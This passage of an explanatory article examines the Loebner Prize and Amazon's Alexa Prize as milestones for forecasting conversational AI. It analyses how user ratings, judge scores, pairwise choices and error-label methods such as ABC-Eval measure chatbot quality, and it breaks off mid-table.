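# Chatbot prizes and human ratings as a way to forecast progress in conversational AI

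## What did the chatbot prizes ask for?

Chatbot prizes are contests in which people talk with computer programs and judge how well the programs did. The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, went each year to the program that judges found most human-like. The Alexa Prize, which Amazon launched in 2016 for teams of university students, offered $1 million for a program that could sustain a good conversation for 20 minutes. Nobody ever won that million or the Loebner Prize's two higher medals. Because the organisers had specified in advance what a winner had to do, people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) used the unclaimed awards as milestones. They could guess the year in which a program would meet the requirements, and later check the guess.

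Both contests tested open-domain dialogue, meaning conversation on any topic with no task to complete. A program that books flights is easy to mark because the passenger either gets the right ticket or doesn't. Open conversation has no such end point, and *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018), the Amazon team's account of the first Alexa Prize, lists this among the main obstacles to measuring progress. Researchers had tried formulas from machine translation, which count the words that a program's output shares with a reference answer. But a question about someone's weekend has thousands of good replies, most of which share hardly a word with any reference answer. Venkatesh and colleagues note from earlier work that the formulas correlate weakly or not at all with what people think of a reply. The contests therefore relied on human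 judges.

The early programs matched keywords to stock phrases. Later chatbots could generate their replies with a language model, a neural network trained to predict text.

### The Turing test and the Loebner Prize

The oldest way of judging a conversational program comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought people could settle only by something like an opinion poll on the meaning of words. The summary of the paper in a later collected edition, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*, lists three participants: a computer, a human interrogator and a human "foil". The interrogator types questions to the other two and tries to work out which is the computer.

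This procedure doesn't specify how long the interrogation may last, who should conduct it, or how many mistakes count as a pass. Turing did predict that by the year 2000 the average interrogator would pick out the computer no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, adds that Turing meant success as a sufficient but not a necessary sign of intelligence, so a program that fails might still be intelligent in some other way.

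Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for the first regular contest on this plan. Shieber served as a referee at the opening event in Boston in November 1991 and described it in detail. The prize committee believed that no program then had any chance in an unrestricted test, so it made the rules easier. Each conversation kept to a single topic chosen by the entrant, and judges had to avoid "trickery or guile". The ten judges were members of the public recruited through a newspaper advertisement, and had no special knowledge of computing. Each ranked the hidden participants from least to most human-like, then drew a line between the supposed computers and the supposed humans. Equipment failures cut the time per conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

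Five of the ten judges classified the winning program as human. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so nonsensical replies fit the topic. Three judges mistook a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human could know that much about him.

The organisers later offered a much larger award for fooling half the judges. In *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (1998), David Powers, a computer scientist who was helping to run the contest, described three levels of prize: a bronze medal and $2,000 for each year's winner, a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that passed the straight Turing test, and a gold medal and $100,000 for one that could also deal with sights and sounds. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that winning silver required fooling half the judges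 in a text conversation. A test of this kind is called a "silver Turing test". Weintraub's keyword program had already fooled half the judges in the contest's first year, so that fraction alone sets hardly any standard. The difficulty depends on the other rules, which had become harder: the choice of topic was free, and half the judges were AI experts, who Powers expected would see through the old tricks. In 1998 the organisers had not yet defined the audio-visual part of the gold test. Powers proposed a version of "show and tell", in which an entrant would receive an object and discuss it.

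The length of the rounds varied over the years. Huma Shah, who helped organise the 2008 contest, recalled that she and her colleague Kevin Warwick thought machines were not ready for the earlier rounds of more than twenty minutes, so they cut the final to five. Shah (2009) pointed out that Turing had also specified five minutes. That year's winner, Elbot, fooled three of its twelve judges. By 2014 the conversations lasted 25 minutes. St Mary's University (2014), which employed one of the human "confederates", reported that four judges compared four programs with four confederates.

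The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011), the host's page on that year's contest, is a good record of the mature format. Thirteen programs answered twenty set questions, such as "How many letters are there in 'banana'?", and university staff and students voted on the answers to choose four finalists. Over four rounds, each judge chatted with every finalist once, always alongside a human, and said which of the pair was the computer. Every judge was right each time, so the silver medal was not awarded, and a program named Rosette won bronze on the judges' rankings. That same afternoon, four schoolboys judged the same four programs in ten-minute rounds. They also identified every program correctly, but ranked Rosette last.

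Loebner's page for the contest, *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, defined the yearly winner as the best of that year's entries, "irrespective of how good it is in an absolute sense". Somebody won bronze every year whether or not the field had advanced, so the award carried little information about the state of the art. Only silver and gold required an entry to meet a fixed standard.

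Even the silver prize was a noisy test, because one final with four judges could barely distinguish a perfect program from a much weaker one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post on the prize as a forecasting milestone, describes the 2018 final as four judges who each questioned every program for 25 minutes, and observes that a perfect program would sometimes lose by bad luck. If a program is indistinguishable from a person, each judge has a 50% chance of guessing wrong, so the chance that fewer than two of the four guess wrong is 5/16, or about 31%. A much weaker program, with only a 30% chance of fooling any one judge, would still fool two or more of them about 35% of the time.

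None of this came up in practice, because no program got close. The BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* reported in 2019 that judges scored entrants out of 100 and that winners typically got about 30. Loebner's funding had ended with his death in 2016. In 2019 the contest moved to Swansea University, where members of the public judged the chatbots and no humans competed against them, so it was no longer a Turing test. AISB (2019), the British AI society that had organised the prize since 2014, counted 17 chatbots at the event and announced a fifth win for Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku. A year later the BBC's *Robot Bores* called the prize defunct.

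### The Alexa Prize

Amazon built its contest around Alexa, its voice assistant, and called the entries socialbots, meaning programs for open-domain social conversation. Venkatesh and colleagues give three reasons why the company did not run another Turing test. A program with access to an encyclopaedia has no reason to answer as a person would, but it may still be good to talk to. An entrant whose only aim is to seem plausible can succeed with bland replies. And a judge who is trying to detect a machine is not paying attention to the quality of the conversation.

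Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2022–23 contest required each team to consist of full-time students from a single accredited university, with a faculty advisor, and barred Amazon's own staff. A commercial laboratory could not enter, even if it had a far better chatbot. Amazon chose up to ten teams and gave each one's university a $250,000 research grant. The results therefore show only what student teams could build in under a year, on Amazon's servers and within its limits on the speed and length of replies.

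A customer took part by saying something like "Alexa, let's chat". Amazon's system then connected the customer to one of the socialbots without saying which team had made it, and the two talked until the customer stopped. Alexa then asked "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and requested a rating from 1 to 5 stars. That wording, which Venkatesh and colleagues give for the first contest, is about willingness to come back. The 2022–23 rules describe the rating slightly differently, as one of satisfaction with the conversation. In both cases customers rated their own conversations, whereas most earlier research had used separate raters who looked at conversations afterwards.

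User ratings decided some of the finalists. In 2022–23, the two socialbots with the highest average user ratings over the last fourteen days of the semifinals reached the final, and Amazon could add up to three more based on its own assessment. In the final, recruited "interactors" talked with the socialbots. Separate judges, who did not know which socialbot they were following, scored each one from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance, coherence and interest. The mean of these scores formed the basis of a composite score. Amazon could also include the semifinal user ratings and the audience's votes, each with the weight of one judge. With three judges, these two additions would make up two-fifths of the composite score.

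The million-dollar award, which Amazon called the Grand Challenge, at first had no numerical standard for quality. *First Annual Alexa Prize* (2016), the launch announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, offered it for "conversing coherently and engagingly with humans for 20 minutes". Amazon's *Alexa, tell me more*, a description of the 2018 contest, repeated this condition. By 2020, when Amazon Science published *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced*, the condition had two numerical parts, and the 2022–23 rules changed it again.

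| Contest | Condition on length | Condition on score | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Coherent and engaging for 20 minutes | None stated | AWS |
| 2018 | Coherent and engaging for 20 minutes | None stated | Amazon |
| 2019–20 | Judges find at least two-thirds of final conversations coherent and engaging for 20 minutes | Composite of 4.0 or higher | Amazon Science |
| 2022–23 | At least two-thirds of final conversations last 20 minutes | Composite of 4.0 or higher | Amazon |

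The Grand Challenge bar is usually stated in its 2020 wording, which requires a composite score of at least 4.0 out of 5, with at least two-thirds of the final conversations coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. The 2018 winner averaged 3.1 from the judges, according to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis* (2018). The 2022–23 rules, in the last row of the table, are slightly looser on length, since a conversation only had to last the required time and its coherence mattered only through the score. These rules are also inconsistent about which score must reach 4.0. The overview gives it as a "user rating", while the clause on the prize money uses the composite score, which comes mainly from judges. Customers and judges may disagree, so a forecaster who had read only the overview could have been predicting the wrong number.

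### Three kinds of judgement

Loebner judges had to decide which of two hidden parties was human, so programs were measured against people. The test therefore has a natural ceiling, reached when judges do no better than chance, but it also penalises a program for being too good. Worswick said that an exact figure for the population of Norway would strike him as unlike a human. The same problem arose in 1991 with Shakespeare.

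Rating chatbots on a scale, as in the Alexa Prize, does not penalise knowledge in this way. But each rater decides for themselves what a 4 means. In the first contest, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, which is large for a scale from 1 to 5.

People can also choose the better of two systems. In five small studies, Venkatesh and colleagues had users rate three socialbots each, and found that users who gave several of them the same score still had a clear order of preference among them. A choice can therefore reveal differences that a coarse scale misses. But it doesn't show how good either system is, because the winner may be the better of two poor programs. In 2020 a firm called Pandorabots set its own chatbot Kuki, formerly Mitsuku, to talk with Facebook's Blenderbot on a live stream. By the time of the BBC's report, Kuki had received 79% of some 15,000 votes, but according to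 the same report, neither program could have fooled anyone into thinking it was human. Pandorabots' ownership of the leading program is another reason for caution. Chatbot Arena, a later website, ranks language models by the same sort of vote on a much larger scale.

### What a forecaster needs from a milestone

A capability milestone is a stated result that would show that AI systems can do something they could not do before. To be useful, it needs resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for settling a forecasting question. Shieber's model of a well-designed prize was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which offered £5,000 in 1959 for flying a half-mile figure of eight and was won in 1977. That condition needs no interpretation, unlike "coherent and engaging". The standard for Amazon's Grand Challenge also changed, so a question written about it in 2017 would have referred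 to a different standard by 2020.

Someone also has to run the test. Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events, has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive, and one of its four criteria is a Turing test of the Loebner silver type. The Loebner contest no longer exists, so whoever settles the question must decide which other test is equivalent. That leaves a lot of room for judgment, because important details of the original test are unclear. The forum post on the silver prize could not establish how much the judges and confederates had known about each other, and a judge who knows the confederates has a far easier job.

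A Loebner medal matters to a forecaster mainly as a proxy, something measured in place of the ability they care about, which might be command of language or general intelligence. Shieber doubted that the medal was a good proxy when the bar was so far out of reach. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner straps springs to his shoes, later winners build bigger springs, and after 25 years the committee announces that the field has made no progress, although the science that will one day produce an aircraft has been advancing. By this argument, a lack of improvement in Loebner Prize entries was weak evidence that AI was making no progress, and it didn't help predict when progress would come.

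Once a question has been settled, forecasters commonly grade the prediction by its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance that a socialbot would meet the prize's standard by some date scores 0.04 if one does and 0.64 if none does. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

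## Did socialbot scores rise as language models improved?

Amazon ran the Alexa Prize five times between 2017 and 2023. The students' programs started with human-written lines, then added replies from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and by 2023 relied on much larger models. Scores did not rise steadily as the models improved. The winner's finals score jumped in 2020 and fell in 2021. The best user rating also fell after 2020, and it was lowest in the round in which teams used language models most.

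| Year | Winner | Finals score | Average finals duration | Best 7-day user rating | 90th-percentile duration | Main technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board (Washington) | 3.17 | 10:22 | – | – | Hand-written dialogue and retrieval |
| 2018 | Gunrock (UC Davis) | 3.1 | 9:59 | – | – | Templates, rules and retrieval |
| 2020 | Emora (Emory) | 3.81 | – | 3.71 | 14:19 | Mostly scripts and templates; some teams add GPT-2 |
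| 2021 | Alquist (Czech Technical University) | 3.28 | 14:14 | 3.56 | 12:07 | Scripts combined with generators of the GPT-2 type |
| 2023 | GauchoChat (UC Santa Barbara) | – | – | 3.50 | 9:08 | Much larger language models |

Durations are in minutes and seconds, and the 90th-percentile duration is the length that one in ten of a socialbot's conversations exceeded. The finals figures come from Amazon Science for 2017, Amazon for 2018 and 2021, and the winning group's own page, Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020), for 2020. The user figures come from a technical paper that Amazon's staff wrote after each round. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues) covers 2020, *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* (Hu, Liu and colleagues) covers 2021, and *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston,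 Flagg and colleagues, 2023) covers the last round. A dash marks a figure that none of these sources gives. The most awkward gap is the 2023 finals score. When Amazon Science announced GauchoChat's win, it said that no team had met the Grand Challenge bar, but not how far short the winner fell.

### Comparing one year with another

The winning score in the finals nearly reached the bar in 2020 and then fell sharply, but the 2020 winner, Emora, was an exception even in its own year. The second and third teams, from Stanford and Czech Technical University, scored 3.17 and 3.14, about the same as the 2017 winner. Alexa's customers also saw less difference between the entries than the judges did. In one week of June 2020, the user ratings of all five finalists were between 3.56 and 3.73.

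Finals scores depend on a handful of people, which makes them hard to compare across years. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that three judges followed each conversation in the 2018 final, and that the conversation ended when a majority of them wanted it to. Gunrock won that year with a score of 3.1, slightly below the 2017 winner's 3.17. During the 2018 competition, Amazon also updated the 2017 winner's data and sent it a small share of customers. Customers rated every 2018 finalist above the old winner, and the best finalist more than 5% above it. With the audience held constant, the socialbots had improved, even though the winning score in the final had fallen.

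User ratings are the better series because they come from far more conversations. Customers spent over 240,000 hours talking with the socialbots in the 2020 round. The average rating across all teams in the semifinals rose from 3.19 in 2018 to 3.47 in 2020, and the top socialbot's rating rose from 3.41 to 3.70. Ratings from repeat customers rose by a similar amount, so new customers who rate generously can't explain all of the rise. Amazon again re-ran the previous winner, which got 3.56 in a June week when the best new socialbot got 3.73. That lead of 0.17 is smaller than the top socialbot's gain of 0.29, although the two figures cover different periods. Some of the 2020 rise may have come from customers rating more generously than before.

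Khatri and colleagues give an average user rating of 3.61 for the 2018 round, well above the 3.19 that Gabriel and colleagues later reported for it. Both can be right, because the 3.19 covers all eight socialbots over the whole of the semifinals, while the 3.61 almost certainly comes from the later months, when customers met only the three finalists. Khatri and colleagues don't date the 3.61, but they report it alongside a median conversation length of 138 seconds and an average of 14.6 turns, compared with 128 seconds and 12.6 turns at the end of the semifinals. Comparing the 3.61 with the 3.47 for 2020 would wrongly suggest that ratings fell. On a like-for-like basis, they rose 8.8%, from 3.19 to 3.47.

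If that explanation is right, the 2018 finalists' average rating late in their round was slightly higher than any weekly average the best socialbots of 2021 and 2023 achieved.

### From scripts to language models

Early socialbots combined modules that each proposed a reply with a ranking step that chose among them. Some modules filled in templates. Gunrock's developers wrote many versions of each template and had the program pick one at random so that it would repeat itself less. Other modules used retrieval, which means finding an existing sentence and reusing it. The Alana team from Heriot-Watt University indexed posts from Reddit forums such as "Today I Learned" and searched them for the nouns in the customer's last remark. When the team tested removing individual modules, removing a rule-based one named after ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, changed its ratings the most.

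For the 2020 round, Amazon offered teams a reply generator based first on GPT and then on GPT-2, which its staff had trained further on more than 10,000 conversations between people. The generator was not ready when the contest began, and many teams had already made other plans. Those that tried generated replies had mixed results. The Athena and DREAM teams reported no benefit from them, while Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal used them throughout and came second. Gabriel and colleagues do not list Emora, the winner, among the teams that used such generators. In Voicebot's *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*, Emora's leader, Sarah Fillwock, said that even complex models trained on huge dialogue datasets had only "hit-and-miss success" with common sense. Emora's finals score is the highest that Amazon or a winning team has published, and it seems to have owed little to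 generated text.

By 2021 the teams were calling Amazon's generator more than 100,000 times a day. Amazon had retrained it on conversations from the previous year's five best socialbots, so even a new team started with a decent program. Ratings in the opening week were 37% higher than in the same week of the 2020 competition. Few teams let the generator run the conversation, though. In Alquist, the winner, students scripted the start of a topic such as a recent film, and a language model wrote the replies that followed. Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize faculty advisors provide insights on the competition* quotes the Athena team, which liked the idea of fully neural systems but thought they needed more structure and control.

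All nine teams in the 2023 round used language models. Amazon supplied its Alexa Teacher Model in versions with 5 and 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Teams also used openly released models from other organisations, the largest being Falcon, with 40 billion. GauchoChat got most of its replies from Vicuna, which has 13 billion. A second component chose among 20 instructions for prompting the model, such as to share a personal fact or offer a thought-provoking quotation, based on the customer's intent, persona and emotion (*GauchoChat*, 2023). Neither GauchoChat nor the runner-up, from the Stevens Institute of Technology, used hand-written dialogue. *Alquist 5.0* (Kobza, Čuhel and colleagues, 2023) describes the third-placed program, which combined dialogue trees with generative models. When a customer said something that the trees didn't cover,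 a language model took over for several turns.

This ranking is evidence of progress that doesn't show up in the yearly ratings. Programs in the same round face the same customers and judges, so changes in either between years don't affect the comparison. In 2020 some good teams found that generated replies added nothing to their scripts. In 2023 the top two teams had written hardly any script, and Johnston and colleagues call that round the first in which programs with so little script were competitive.

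### Why ratings fell after 2020

The best 7-day rating fell by 0.15 between 2020 and 2021 and by another 0.06 by 2023. OpenAI released its text chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, so any effect it had on people's expectations can't explain the first, larger fall.

Amazon's staff also suspected rising expectations in 2021, and they had some evidence. They re-ran Emora for a small share of customers, who rated it 9.7% lower than customers had at the end of the previous semifinals. The new finalists' average was down by only 4.1%, so they had gained relative to Emora. Customers may have become harder to please, but Emora had also got worse because its knowledge of films and news was a year out of date. Nobody had updated it, whereas Amazon had updated the old winners for earlier reruns. The rerun therefore can't show how much of the lower rating came from a change in the audience.

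A second measurement suggests that the replies really had become worse. Amazon's annotators graded individual replies on a five-point scale with a written definition for each grade, from "poor" (incomprehensible) to "excellent" (could have come from a person). The finalists' average fell from 2.88 in 2020 to 2.46 in 2021. Higher customer expectations don't explain this drop, because the annotators used fixed definitions. The teams' own choices may well have caused it. Emora's developers had rebuilt it around semantic parsing, which turns each remark into logical statements, and their hand-made rules covered less of what customers said. Alquist's developers had cut back scripts that had worked well so that they could experiment with generated replies. Hu and colleagues consider this experimentation a major factor, and it is the best-supported explanation for the 2021 fall.

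Similarly, new teams in the 2023 round tried to build language models into their programs from the outset, and their scores began 0.3 points below those of the new teams of 2021. The teams caught up before the semifinals.

Johnston and colleagues believe that public access to chatbots had raised what customers expected of a socialbot by 2023. This is plausible, but they offer no survey of customers and report no rerun of the 2021 winner, which would have been the obvious test. Their account of the ratings is also unclear. They conclude that ratings were lower overall than in 2021, yet elsewhere they say that the best user experience had overtaken that of 2021 by the final. The second claim uses the highest rating that any finalist got on a single day of each week, which is a much noisier measure than a seven-day average. A fall of 0.06 is small enough that a change in who gave ratings could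 have caused it. Such a change occurred after the semifinals, when customers with a screen could tap a rating instead of speaking it, and the share of conversations over 30 seconds that received a rating rose from 45% to 55%.

Screens were new to the contest in 2023, and the direct evidence indicates that they did not lower ratings or shorten conversations. On devices with a screen, the best 7-day rating was 3.54, against 3.50 overall, and the 90th-percentile duration was 14:27, against 9:08. Conversations on screen devices were about as long as the best of 2020, so conversations on devices without screens presumably brought the overall duration down. Screens may still have hurt scores indirectly. The final took place entirely on screen devices, so the finalists had to spend time on images, text displays and animated faces, and Johnston and colleagues say that this drew effort away from raising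 customer satisfaction.

The customers also varied from year to year. In 2020 many were stuck at home by the pandemic, and according to the Voicebot report, some told the teams they were glad to have a socialbot to talk to. If loneliness raised that year's ratings, part of the later fall was a return to normal, though none of Amazon's papers tests this. In 2023 Amazon changed the opening phrase from "Alexa, let's chat" to "Alexa, open Alexa Prize". It also advertised the contest on its devices' home screens, and the share of traffic from devices with a screen rose to nearly half. Both changes could have affected who took part. Carnegie Mellon's team found that customers who asked for the socialbot specifically were much less likely to leave early than those who used a general phrase about chatting.

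A small study from 2018 shows how much the mix of new and returning users can affect ratings. When Emory's program that year, Iris, suggested topics to suit each person, returning users rated it 4.02 on average and new users 3.22. Without those suggestions, returning users rated it 2.80 and new users 3.65. Only 52 returning users tried the version without suggestions, so the exact sizes of these gaps deserve little weight, but they are several times larger than any year-to-year change in the best user rating.

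Speech recognition is a weaker explanation, because Amazon's kept improving. By the end of the 2018 round, its word error rate in these conversations was 55% lower than when the contest began. But the remaining errors may have hurt the newer programs more. Gabriel and colleagues fed their GPT-based generators conversation histories that contained recognition errors and found the models very sensitive to them, so they trained on simulated errors. A keyword script can often carry on after a misheard word, whereas a generator may build its whole reply around the mistake. A model that does well in text could therefore do worse in spoken conversation. None of the papers estimates how much this lowered ratings.

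Delay was probably a bigger handicap by 2023. A silence of a few seconds that a person typing would ignore sounds like a fault in a spoken conversation. Johnston and colleagues call the wait for a reply a critical factor in customers' ratings, though they publish no figures relating the two. The teams worked hard to hide the delay. GauchoChat began with a short remark, which gave its large model several more seconds to compose the rest of the reply. Chirpy Cardinal guessed several things the customer might say next and had Falcon prepare answers in advance. If the customer said something else, the program used a smaller, faster model.

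Many teams chose smaller models to respond faster and save money. This explanation matters most directly for forecasts, because it makes the 2023 ratings weak evidence about the best language model of 2023. No team published a test of the same socialbot with a much larger model and no extra delay, so it is unknown how many rating points teams lost by using smaller models.

Bigger models might not have been enough to raise scores. GauchoChat's developers pointed out that language models learn to respond to instructions and had not been trained to take the lead when a user runs out of things to say. The team's ratings rose by about 0.5 after it added the component that chose instructions, and by 0.3 to 0.4 after it added one that changed the subject when the user seemed bored. The Stevens team reported a gain of 0.4 to 0.5 after further training its models on made-up conversations. These are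 mostly before-and-after comparisons from programs that were changing in other ways at the same time, so the true effects may be smaller. Still, each reported gain is larger than the fall in the best user rating since 2020, which suggests that how a team steered its model mattered more than the year it competed.

### After 2023

When Amazon announced the 2018 winner, it invited universities to enter the next contest. Amazon Science did not mention a sixth round when it announced the 2023 results, and the published scores end with those results.

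The scores stop with student programs built on the open models of early 2023, so they don't show whether a voice assistant from 2025 or 2026 would reach 4.0. To find out, someone would have to recruit interactors and judges and hold the final again. High ratings from an assistant's ordinary customers would not be equivalent to the judges' scores. Since only student teams could enter, AI could also become good enough to pass the test without anyone ever winning the prize. Forecasting when AI would reach that level was therefore a different question from forecasting when Amazon would pay out the million.

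## What does a user's rating of a chatbot measure?

After the first Alexa Prize, Amazon's staff tried to work out what the customers' ratings depended on. Venkatesh and colleagues combined measures of engagement, coherence and topic into one score per socialbot, which predicted the average user rating fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. Individual customers' ratings were much less predictable. The team trained a model on about 60,000 rated conversations to predict them, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.352 with the actual ratings.

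### Averages and single ratings

Each data point behind the 0.66 is a whole socialbot, and only 15 socialbots went live. In Venkatesh and colleagues' worked example, a socialbot earns a point for each measure on which it is statistically level with the two socialbots that customers rated highest. The measures include median conversation length, the number of consecutive turns on one subject, and response error rate, which is the share of replies that Amazon's annotators marked as incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate.

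The 0.66 correlation deserves some suspicion. With 15 data points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The measures in the example also include the average user rating itself, so the comparison is partly circular. The combined score tracked user ratings less closely than one of its parts, the response error rate, which alone had a correlation of −0.88 with them. Reducing each measure to a point or no point probably discarded too much information.

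The link between bad replies and ratings is better supported. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (Guo, Metallinou and colleagues, 2018) studied one month of the same contest and also found that socialbots with fewer bad replies had higher average ratings. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.717, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The 0.352 is also a Spearman correlation, but each of its data points is one conversation. The model's inputs included the words both sides used, the number of turns, the duration and the socialbot's response time. Its typical error was 1.34 stars. Guessing the overall average every time would have given a typical error of about 1.5 stars, the standard deviation of the ratings.

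Customers disagreed enormously about the same socialbot. Guo and colleagues put the standard deviation of ratings within each socialbot at about 1.52, and for that reason they compared only averages. Suppose that each rating equals the socialbot's true average plus a personal deviation, and that these deviations have a standard deviation of σ. The mean of *n* independent ratings then has

standard error = σ / √*n*

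A single rating typically differs from a socialbot's true average by a star and a half, while the mean of 10,000 ratings differs from it by about 0.015. The six best socialbots in the study averaged between 3.06 and 3.51. Which of the six a customer talked to therefore explains only about 1% of the variance in individual ratings. If two socialbots' true averages differ by 0.1, each needs about 1,800 ratings before the gap exceeds the margin of error. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of ratings, so it could rank its entries with some confidence.

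However, averaging only removes deviations that cancel out between people. If a slow reply annoys nearly everyone, or a lockdown makes most customers glad of company, a million ratings contain the same bias as a thousand. Ratings also vary with the subject of the conversation. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) reports an average rating of 3.60 for conversations about science and technology and 2.14 for those about the arts, a much wider gap than that between the best and sixth-best socialbots. Part of the gap between subjects must come from the socialbots' weakness on the arts, but a change in what customers want to discuss could still move the yearly average.

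Customers also can't penalise a fault they never see. One of the six socialbots that Guo and colleagues compared used each of its topic words about 20 times on average, against 6 to 12 times for the other five, and had far fewer topic words. Its rating of 3.13 was still in line with the others. Because Amazon assigned socialbots at random, few customers talked to this one often enough to notice the repetition, which a daily user would have noticed quickly.

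### When two panels disagree

Over a thousand Amazon employees also volunteered to judge the 2017 socialbots. Ram and colleagues found that the employees' ranking correlated with the public's at 0.93, but the employees' scores were 20% lower on average. Venkatesh and colleagues report an average rating of 3.0 from all customers, 2.8 from those who had talked with the same socialbot at least twice, and 2.4 from recruited evaluators whom Amazon had asked to concentrate on how engaging the conversation was. They suspect that people rate more harshly when they set out to scrutinise a socialbot.

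A stricter panel does no harm if the aim is to rank the entries, but it makes a fixed target such as Amazon's 4.0 harder to reach. A socialbot that averaged 4.0 with customers would get 3.2 from a panel that was 20% stricter.

In 2020 the finals judges' ratings differed from customers' ratings in ways that strictness alone doesn't explain. Stanford's entry, Chirpy Cardinal, finished the customer phase with a rating of 3.6, within 0.1 of the highest-ranked systems according to *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See et al., 2020). The judges gave it only 3.17, and they also rated Czech Technical University's entry at least 0.4 lower than customers did. But they rated Emora, the winner, slightly higher than customers did.

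Chance could explain some of this, since each final had few judges. But customers and judges also rated conversations of very different lengths. Half of Chirpy Cardinal's conversations with customers ended within 2 minutes and 16 seconds, so the typical customer heard little more than the opening. The finals judges rated conversations meant to last 20 minutes. A socialbot that was charming for the first two minutes but had little to offer afterward could do well with customers and badly in the final.

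### The trouble with five stars

Ratings were optional, and in 2023 about half of the conversations longer than 30 seconds went unrated. Nobody knows how customers felt about those conversations. Amazon also changed how it requested ratings during the first contest. According to Ram and colleagues, it first asked customers at the end of a conversation to help the university teams improve, and during the semifinals it asked them to help select the finalists. Customers may well rate differently when they think they are voting than when they think they are giving students feedback.

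Those who do respond apply their own standards. Venkatesh and colleagues found low agreement between users, and note that one person may give a socialbot five stars for its humour while another finds the same socialbot ignorant. Some customers gave ratings like "three and a half", so Amazon added support for fractions.

Raters' standards also shift with experience. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) warn in *ACUTE-EVAL* that the first systems a person rates strongly affect the scores they give to later ones, an effect called anchoring. They conclude that scale ratings from different papers are generally not comparable, so researchers testing a new chatbot must collect fresh ratings of the old ones at the same time. Amazon's reruns of past winners served this purpose.

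A user also has to give one score to the whole conversation, even if parts of it were good and parts were bad. A customer who enjoyed ten minutes about films and then heard the socialbot contradict itself can only give a middling score, such as a 3, which doesn't show what went wrong.

### Choosing between two conversations

Li and colleagues at Facebook proposed replacing the rating scale with a choice. In their method, ACUTE-Eval, a judge reads two complete conversations side by side, focuses on one speaker in each, and must pick one of the two in answer to a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" If two chatbots are equally good, each should win about half of the comparisons, so a binomial test can check whether a lead is larger than chance would produce.

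The researchers chose their questions by experiment. For each of two tasks, they took one pair of conversations that compared a person with a weak, repetitive chatbot, and collected about 20 answers to each of 13 wordings. For the question about a long conversation, 87.5% of judges chose the same speaker. For questions about how interesting the speakers were, agreement was 86.7% with the best wording but only 69.6% when the question asked which speaker was more boring. These figures overstate how much judges usually agree, because the researchers picked pairs with an obvious difference. If 20 judges answered at random, the more popular answer would still get about 59% of the votes on average.

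When Li and colleagues compared real chatbots, asking judges to choose between two chatbots, as ACUTE-Eval does, was sometimes more sensitive than using a rating scale and sometimes less. On a task about discussing Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-Eval showed significant differences in 8 of the 10 possible pairings, while scale ratings showed them in 6. On a task in which the speakers took on invented personalities, scale ratings of engagement had shown significant differences in 5 of 9 pairings. ACUTE-Eval showed them in only 3 when judges read conversations between a chatbot and a person, but in all 9 when they read conversations that each chatbot had held with itself.

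In the Wikipedia task, the rating scale and the transcript comparisons also gave very different results for how close one chatbot was to a human. This chatbot picked its replies from existing text and had no access to the encyclopaedia. People scored 1.2 points higher than it did for engagement on the scale, but judges who compared the transcripts preferred the human speaker only 48% of the time. People who take part in a conversation may notice things that readers of a transcript miss, or the two groups of raters may have differed in some other way. A forecaster who read only the comparison in 2019 would have thought that a chatbot had already caught up with people.

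### Counting mistakes

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tests a more laborious alternative called ABC-Eval. It breaks the judgement into small factual questions that an annotator answers yes or no for every reply, such as whether the chatbot contradicts itself, ignores what the user just said or gets a fact wrong. The full list has 16 such labels, and a chatbot's result on each is the percentage of its replies that fit the description.

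The researchers, from the university that built Emora, had 46 undergraduates hold 400 typed conversations of about 30 turns each with four chatbots, including Emora. Experienced annotators then judged the conversations by four methods, and a second annotator repeated the work on 100 of them to measure agreement. Before starting a set of labels, annotators practised on three specially written conversations and had to pass a test on the last one.

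The researchers developed this training after a poor first pilot, in which agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Annotators complained that they had too many labels to keep in mind. After the researchers split the work into smaller tasks, alpha rose to 0.49, though part of the gain came from better-educated annotators. In the main study, annotators agreed more on most of the ABC-Eval labels than on most of the scale ratings or pairwise choices.

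Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots had significantly different results under each method, at the 5% level and with 32 conversations per chatbot. Each range below covers all of a method's qualities or labels.

| Method | Annotator's task | Median minutes per conversation | Pairs told apart, out of 6 |
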